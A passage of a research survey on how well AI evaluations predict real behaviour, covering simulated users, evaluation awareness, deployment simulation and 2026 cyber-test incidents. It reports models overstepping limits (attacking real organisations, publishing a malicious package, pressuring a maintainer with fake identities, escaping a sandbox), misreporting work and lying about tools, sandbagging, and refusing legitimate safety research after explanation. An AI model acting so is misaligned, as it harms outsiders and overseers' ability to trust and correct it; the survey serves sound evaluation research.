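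A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. Four models specially trained to imitate users all produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, since a competent agent may fail when the simulated customer can't keep to the task. Asking a general-purpose model to act more like a person doesn't reliably help. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but its results moved further from those with people.

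Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that testing with simulated customers underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others in the same benchmark. They used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose the tasks so that the agent's average success with a simulated customer was 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, a small difference because the errors partly cancelled out in the average. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

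Some of the apparent underestimate on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers picked them. They ran each task five times with the simulator and sorted the tasks by the results. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time, and would then seem easier when people tried it. The overestimate on the moderately difficult tasks is better evidence. The agent's average across all the retail tasks was about 68%, so chance alone would tend to raise the success rate of a group that scored 60% with the simulator, but the rate fell when people took the simulator's place.

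A test with one simulated customer gives a single score, which hides differences between customers. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer also raised the same agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a company that tested two agents with different simulators could mistake the simulator's effect for a better agent.

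Simulation may even lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40%. With real customers, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on how well the agent carries out tasks, when real customers might benefit more from an agent that noticed misunderstandings.

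Some of these faults are easy to detect without human participants. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, checking whether the simulated user reveals information too early, makes up facts or ends the conversation too soon. These checks show whether the simulated user followed its instructions, but not whether a person would have behaved the same way.

The human participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. They considered 70.6% of the conversations with a failing score successful, and 33% of those with a passing score unsuccessful or only partly successful. A passing score was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the customer was satisfied. But a customer may be delighted with a refund that the company's rules forbid, so a company would want to know both whether the customer was satisfied and whether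 the AI followed the rules.

### Practice networks without defenders

Security tests can leave out the defenders an attacker would face. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far a model can get in an attack on a practice network, often called a *cyber range*. These networks lack active defenders, whereas security staff at a well-protected company may notice an intruder, disconnect compromised machines and change stolen passwords.

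Leaving defenders out of a test makes it easier for an attack to succeed. In an invented example, a model completes a 30-step attack on 60% of its attempts in a practice network with no defenders. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and stopping it at each step, it would get through all 30 steps unnoticed only about 21% of the time, and its success rate would fall to about 13%. Even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. As with a repair tested in a container, a failure in the practice network is therefore stronger evidence of how the model would do against a defended network than a success is.

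The calculation above can also underestimate a model. A model facing no defenders doesn't need to avoid detection, so it may use a fast, noisy method even if it could have used a stealthier one. An empty network also has no employees, whereas a real attacker may get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password. But many real organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, or at all, and an undefended practice network may be a reasonable imitation of theirs. Evaluators should therefore state which kind of target a test is meant to represent.

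### Results that arrive after the next model

The biology trial ended in August 2025, but its results did not appear until February 2026. METR published its first developer trial within weeks of the last task, but the participant who wrote about it still thought that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The participant already found that newer models needed much less guidance than the ones they had used earlier in the study.

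It is hard to measure how much has changed since then. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, one of which is that lines of code are as valuable and the code as concise as before. Becker and colleagues had avoided counting code because AI can lead people to write more of it without getting more done. Anthropic's staff also work in a different setting from the maintainers of old open-source projects. Kwa's figure therefore does not refute the 19% slowdown, but it is a good reason not to assume that the slowdown describes work in 2026.

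Faster methods are less convincing than the trials. In a report on a survey of AI users, METR (2026) calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. They are cheap enough to repeat with each new model, but people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities. The developers in the first trial, for example, thought they had become 20% faster when they had become 19% slower.

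Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could use simulated customers to compare many agents, then have people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. Developers would still need people, but they could run a human check on each new model without repeating the whole study.

METR is considering several changes to its trials. More developers might agree to work without AI for a while if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But people who refuse to give up AI would then be even less likely to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but it would bring back the artificial tasks that the first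 trial was designed to avoid.

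## Safety tests that models can recognise, and tests built from real usage

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. This is less of a concern when testing a customer-service agent, which presumably tries to help whether the customer is a person or another model. People often treat three claims about this problem as a single finding, though each needs separate evidence: that models can tell tests from real use, that they say so, and that they act differently as a result. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests and that some of them say so, but the evidence that this changes their behaviour is more mixed.

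### Telling a test from real use

Models can very easily recognise most existing tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its conversations and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each of six groups of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly referred to obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

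*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that smaller open models also rely heavily on format to recognise tests. When the researchers rewrote the prompts in another format, the models could no longer reliably identify the tests. But a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, still separated tests from real use almost perfectly. The models apparently had the information but didn't use it in their answers.

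*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add a marker to its output when it classified a prompt as a test. Across 16 benchmarks, it added the marker most often on capability tests with structured answer formats. Cues about the intent behind a request did not affect whether it added the marker. This model may therefore be less likely to mark a harmful request in ordinary wording as a test than a harmless multiple-choice question.

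These experiments mostly measure how well a model can recognise a test when it has been asked or trained to look for one. A model doing ordinary work may never consider whether it is being tested, just as people can overlook signs that a photograph is staged until someone asks them to check.

### Saying so

Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to safety researchers during tests, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". Such suspicions appeared in 10% to 15% of its behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports another significant increase.

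Training may explain part of the rise. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared three training stages of the open model OLMo 3. The model mentioned tests about equally often after the first two stages, but much more often after the last, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check. This may be because models learn to anticipate what a grader will reward, and come to think about graders in general.

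OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broader term, *verbalized metagaming*, for a model's written reasoning about how a grader will score or reward it. The broader term is useful because such reasoning is often muddled. In one example from OpenAI, a model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so a reader can't tell which one the model thinks it is in.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written descriptions. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, these descriptions indicated awareness of being tested at a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 on which the model never mentioned a test. The same tool gave a rate of about 4% on real use, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence that the model recognised a test. Researchers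 also have no independent record of what the model believed to check the descriptions against.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell a model it is being tested and see what changes. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game in which an agent can pay to avoid running over animals. Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 19% to 10% when the instructions called the game an evaluation, while Claude Haiku 4.5's did not change significantly. When the instructions said that animal deaths affected the score, both models' rates fell below 1%.

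Models that mentioned a simulation or an evaluation in their reasoning were no more likely to spare the animals. Knowing what the test measured therefore mattered much more than knowing it was a test. The large drop doesn't show the models were hiding anything, since a model that learns the scoring rule may treat it as an instruction.

Telling models about a test can also make them underperform. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that models distorted information and took risky actions less often when they knew about the test, but underperformed slightly more. A developer who measured only distortion and risky actions would see an improvement, even though the underperformance might lead them to underestimate dangerous capabilities.

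One group of researchers edited the reasoning that eight *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, wrote before answering. They used four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted, a third of the way through the reasoning, a sentence about being in an evaluation and let the model continue, which hardly changed the answers. Inserting the sentence at the start had more effect on some questions, and made political answers noncommittal 11 percentage points more often. The models may settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

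The same benchmarks rarely provoked bad behaviour, so awareness could do little to improve it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* summarises research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found instead that models' remarks about tests go along with inflated safety scores. But the research's causal evidence came from one model, Kimi K2.5, on one benchmark.

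A model can recognise a test without saying so, and editing the text can't remove that awareness. Researchers therefore also use *steering*, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity as it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which weakening a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic later also found that suppressing patterns associated with evaluation awareness made Claude Mythos more willing to cooperate with misuse.

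These experiments are good evidence that the patterns affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that they do so by making the model think it is in a test. A pattern that marks a request as suspicious could also make the model refuse it directly. Feng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in an open model called QwQ-32B:

1. They compared sentences in which the model mentioned a test with the rest of its reasoning, and found the *neurons* (individual units of the network) whose activity differed most.
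2. They held those neurons at their usual level for the rest of the reasoning while the model answered prompts. With 5,000 neurons held, the model almost stopped mentioning tests.
3. They measured how often it refused harmful requests. Refusals fell even on questions where the model had not mentioned a test in either condition. With 30,000 neurons held, they fell from 56.5% to 46.4% on those questions, compared with 54.5% when the researchers held random neurons instead.
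4. They repeated the experiment but restored the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model directly towards refusal.

About half of the fall in refusals (48% to 57%, depending on the number of neurons) came from losing this direct push. The missing remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10%, and possibly nothing. Unspoken awareness could account for at most the remaining 39% to 47%, which may also include other internal changes. For this model, attributing the whole fall to evaluation awareness would overstate its effect by a factor of about two or more. The experiment concerns refusals of harmful questions, so it doesn't show whether awareness would stop a model from sabotaging its user's work.

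The effect may even depend on the purpose a model assigns to the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with requests from a safety benchmark when it took them for a test of instruction-following than when it took them for a test of its boundaries. Averaging the two cases together could hide large effects in opposite directions.

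### Odd scenarios without any intent to look good

A model may also behave differently in a test because the situation is different. Many safety tests combine events that rarely occur together at work, such as proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to ignore it and nobody else to contact. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found that these conditions prompted much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour, such as emailing a regulator when nobody had asked it to. The model looked better in more realistic versions, where it could reach a person and took its concern to them.

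The same paper cites Gram, a framework for testing Google's Gemini agents. Measured sabotage in Gram fell almost to zero when researchers made the environments more realistic and gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave. If the agents had been hiding sabotage from tests they recognised, more realism should have revealed more of it. But having fewer nudges could also have reduced sabotage, so the result doesn't rule out some hiding.

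A model might also try to give researchers what they seem to want. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tests this idea by steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b. Strengthening patterns associated with sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised the model's awareness of being evaluated about as much as strengthening patterns associated with scheming. A model that recognises a test may therefore be trying to please the tester, perhaps even by acting like a villain, rather than hiding a plan.

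The remedy depends on the explanation. If odd scenarios cause the gap, testers can close it by using ordinary ones. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, testers have to remove every sign it could use to detect one. According to the safe-to-dangerous argument, they can never remove one of those signs, which is the absence of real danger.

One OpenAI result shows how hard it can be to choose between the explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may well have learned to respect limits, but a critic of OpenAI's evidence argues that a test with bait placed in the harness is easy to recognise, and that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI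 also warns in the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

When a model says it is in a simulation, its bad behaviour deserves more weight as evidence than its good behaviour. Models sometimes say this in real use too, and Claude Mythos 5 once mistook real people for simulated ones. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

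### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid many signs of a test by starting from conversations that really happened. OpenAI calls its version of this method *deployment simulation*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and the accompanying paper by Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, after removing information that identifies the users, and keep each conversation up to that message.
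2. Discard the old model's reply and have the new model answer instead.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use a fixed set of AI graders to count the known kinds. The rate for each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, including hateful content and lying about using tools. The sample covered only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

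The simulated conversations looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2:

| Source of the conversation | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
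| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Some models might still be able to tell the simulation from real use, even though the rates were similar. GPT-5.2 judged each record separately rather than comparing a real reply with a simulated one. The simulated conversations in this comparison also came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, so the earlier replies were its own. In a simulation before release, those replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice the difference.

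### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, meaning that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast that close would be between about 6.7 and 15. Separately, Williams and colleagues use 1.5 as the threshold for counting a change between releases as large.

A median error of 1.5 is less impressive when many rates barely change between models. On the rates that the paper lists for GPT-5.4, the simulation had a median error of about 1.5, but so did simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. In the planned statistical comparison, the simulation did not beat this assumption overall. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and came closer than the assumption for 8 of them.

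Individual forecasts varied widely in quality, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation's forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. It was much more accurate for lying about tools, where it predicted the rate would roughly triple.

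A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the forecast direction, but the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) rose despite being forecast to fall. A large forecast change was therefore a reason to investigate, but not a reliable prediction.

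Williams and colleagues better predict the direction of change by simulating both the old and the new model, so that errors common to both can cancel out. Across three releases, a type of banned content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulations predicted the right direction in 12 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, did so in 7. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulations were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

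Most of these comparisons were made retrospectively, on earlier releases. For GPT-5.4, the team filed its first forecasts before release. After release, but before looking at the outcomes, it revised them to improve the simulation. The revised forecasts are a fair test of the method, although nobody could have used them to decide whether to release the model.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the mix of conversations then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation's software and tools. This environment mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

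Finding unknown problems is harder to evaluate than predicting known ones. The automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in ChatGPT during the period, so this one success is weak evidence of how often the search would miss rarer problems.

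Outside auditors can't normally use private conversations, so the researchers repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With this data, the method is too imprecise to replace the developer's own forecasts, but it gives outsiders a rough way to check them.

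### Imitating the tools

Replaying a chat only requires generating a new reply, but replaying a coding agent's session also requires files, commands and network services that respond to what the agent does. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the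 imitating model had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is close to a perfect imitation as far as GPT-5.4 could tell, although a stronger model might notice more. The original session is also least useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A new kind of misbehaviour could easily cause this, so the imitation may be poorest in the cases where testers most need it.

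### A simulated job at an AI company

Some dangerous situations rarely appear in past conversations. UK AISI wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model, the *auditor*, acts out a scenario for the model under test by playing the user and inventing the results of every command.

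Auditors often invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. To make the scenarios more convincing, the researchers examined the requests Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied its tools and how it manages a conversation. They then had a model summarise tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, and ran those tasks in their simulation. This gave them real and simulated records of the same kinds of work.

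When the Claude models saw one record of a test and one of real use and had to pick the test, most did worse than chance. The best model, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. This result applies only to ordinary tasks. The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the work in them was unusually sensitive.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes two kinds of awareness that a model is being tested. *Environment-driven* awareness comes from unconvincing users and tools, and the imitation removed most of it. *Task-driven* awareness comes from the task itself, so more convincing tools can't remove it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the scenario around it.

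A test can still be useful when the task itself makes the model suspect that it is being tested. If an AI company gave the model the same sensitive job in real use, the model might be just as suspicious, and the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour. The test is misleading if real jobs look more ordinary than the simulated ones.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but the researchers judged every flagged run they sampled to be a false alarm. When the models could reason before answering, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its result is much weaker evidence. The researchers also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

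Both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. The researchers later saw the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text that described the study's scenarios. It also refused at first to help edit transcripts so that other models would mistake a test for real use, but agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation. These two anecdotes show that the refusals also happened outside simulated jobs, though they don't establish how often.

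### Using the real harness

Ahlqvist and colleagues go further and run the model inside the program that customers use, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex for OpenAI's. Their tool, DISH, intercepts the messages between the program and the model. The model receives the program's real instructions, tool descriptions and reminders, while the auditor still supplies the user's requests and the results of commands.

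They combine this with *critique refinement*, which improves the auditor's actions one at a time. The auditor drafts an action, and a copy of the model under test explains what makes it look artificial. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor writes four drafts, revises each twice this way, and continues with the best.

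The researchers measure success by showing the model an audit and a real conversation and asking which is more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

| Model | Chose the ordinary audit | Chose the audit with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

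Critique refinement clearly helps, but all four models still recognised most of the audits. In a separate set of coding tests, the real harness alone raised the rate at which models chose the audit from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other models were small enough to be due to chance. With both methods together, GPT-5.5 still chose the audit only 9% of the time.

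These rates are far from UK AISI's near-chance result partly because most of the audits involved unusual, high-stakes tasks. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 even when Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 ordinary coding sessions. Newer models may also be better at spotting a simulation than the ones UK AISI tested.

Greater realism also changed which faults the audits found. In ordinary audits, the user often announced a harmful aim and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the harm was part of routine work, as in the realistic audits, the model more often went along with it, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. In the realistic audits, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it had not done. A developer who used only the ordinary audits would have underestimated these faults in both models and overestimated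 GPT-5.5's tendency to take drastic action.

Realism also has drawbacks. The auditor sometimes drifts away from the behaviour it is supposed to test, especially when GPT-5.5 provides the criticism. For the same money, longer audits that tried several approaches found more worrying behaviour, although they were less realistic. A model that helps write its own test could also, in principle, influence the result. The researchers saw no sign of this but did not investigate it in depth.

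### Adding a test to a real session

LURE, by Ivanov and Africa (2026), combines real usage with a situation the tester chooses. As Ahlqvist and colleagues describe it, the method replays a real agent session and appends a test request. In an invented example, the model receives the record of a long session spent repairing a payroll program, followed by a request to switch off the log of salary changes.

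The tester has to invent only the last message, so most of what the model reads is genuine. Because the tester chooses the request, LURE can test for a harm that users have never asked for, which deployment simulation can't do. But LURE can't estimate how often that harm would occur, because the tester also decides how often to request it. Its main weakness is probably that a request that doesn't fit the user's earlier messages could reveal the test. If the model acts on the request, someone also has to imitate the results of its actions.

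### Rare harms and new uses

Deployment simulation can estimate how often a harm will occur only if the harm appears in the sample. In its experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A model that fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations would fail about 100 times on a service that handled a billion. But a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure, and OpenAI would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance.

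Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, the same reweighting method used for easy and hard cases. This would let testers find rare harms with fewer samples, provided that the old conversations contain the situations that cause them. But people may give a more capable model work that they never gave its predecessor, and a new tool may allow actions that no earlier conversation could include. Using the most recent conversations helps with gradual changes, but not with a use that begins on the day of release.

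The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but the simulation could still miss harms that build up over a long conversation.

Comparing forecasts with real use after release can't correct every error either. The graders often need a model's written reasoning to recognise deception. If a model leaves its intentions out of that reasoning, the graders will miss the same misconduct before and after release. The forecast could then match the observed rate exactly even though both were far too low.

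## Cyber tests in which the supposed simulation was the real internet

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. This happened in 2026, when models in security exercises run by Anthropic and by UK AISI attacked real organisations and people while describing them as part of the exercise. Anthropic's testers thought their exercises were not connected to the internet. UK AISI's testers had given their models internet access but did not expect them to use it against real people.

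### Four exercises with an open connection

Anthropic regularly runs capture-the-flag exercises before it releases a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four of these exercises, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

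| Model | What disrupted the exercise | How the model described the outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing; it reached the internet near the start | Parts of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours | Parts of a sealed copy of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the hidden text on its target | Real, but included in the exercise |
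| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Machines set up for the exercise |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably run by security companies that examine new packages. The model then entered one company's live database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

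The testers had relied on a claim about the environment without confirming it. They could have tried to open a public web page from inside the exercise before the first run. To be reliable, the check would have had to cover every machine, because the research model's connection ran through the machines it was supposed to attack, not through its own workspace.

The exercises also gave the models little help in recognising a mistake. No prompt listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. The early Opus 4.6 noticed that its task had become impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness stopped it, and seven later attempts also failed. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending the task without penalty. The model used it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

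Anthropic's first search for such incidents was incomplete too. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company began looking after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. It searched about 141,000 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed other runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident among them in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and found no other case as serious.

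### A connection that the testers had opened

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test with a different fault. The institute deliberately gave models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

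In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

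Checking whether the internet was real would not have been enough here. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". The model still treated the project's developers as part of the scenario. A practice network with an open internet connection mixes real and invented people and systems, so the model had to work out which ones belonged to the exercise. Its instructions did not tell it to leave outsiders alone.

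In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. UK AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because the model also attacked outsiders in runs where it had the instructions it needed. It has since tightened its controls on internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

The OpenAI incident was a third kind of failure. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Trying to open a web page before the run would not have revealed this danger, because the environment was still closed then. *openai offers straight laced postmortem* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and halted its cyber tests on 19 July after noticing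 suspicious activity inside the company. UK AISI also cites cases at Meta and Google, so the problem was not confined to one developer or one testing partner.

### What Mythos 5 could have noticed

Mythos 5's run in Anthropic's exercise contained plenty of evidence that it had reached the real internet. To test whether the model could interpret this evidence, Anthropic showed each command's result in isolation to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output clearly identified the system as real for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, the output described the results as part of the simulation, and for 27% it didn't address the question.

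Part of this gap arose because the question required the copies to decide, which the model in the run never had to do. The model in the run also had good reason to start with a different expectation, because its instructions said there was no internet and the practice network where it started was simulated. A sensible person in its position might have dismissed the first few odd results too.

But evidence should add up, even for someone who starts out 99% sure of being in a simulation. If each new observation is independent and twice as likely in the real world, seven of them make the real world the more likely explanation. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and its stated confidence mostly moved toward being in a simulation. Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish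 the package, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

The model sometimes came close to recognizing that it was on the real internet. At one point it wrote that the package site "smells like the REAL internet" and that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable. But in the same passage it decided that it was probably in a simulation. It never tested this systematically.

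The research model ran tests and discussed the results at length. Some results were ambiguous, such as a few replies that seemed to arrive too fast to have crossed the internet. But separate copies judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model itself had interpreted only 31% that way. In replays of the same deliberation, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. More checking didn't help much when the model demanded stronger proof for one answer than for the other.

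### Changing the evidence

Anthropic then used *resampling*, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the record, to see whether its next actions change. In one case, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package, after editing the latest results to look more clearly real, for instance by adding genuine-looking security certificates. The edit raised the share of replays in which the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to about 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%.

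The 88% includes hedged remarks. In one replay the model wrote that it was looking at the real site "or a very complete simulation" and was "proceeding regardless". So the experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5 became convinced its target was real and attacked anyway. But raising the possibility made no clear difference to its actions, whereas a careful agent would have stopped to check.

A plain statement had much more effect. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation, the model never continued by its original route. In 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Mythos 5 apparently stopped its attack only when it was almost certain that the target was real.

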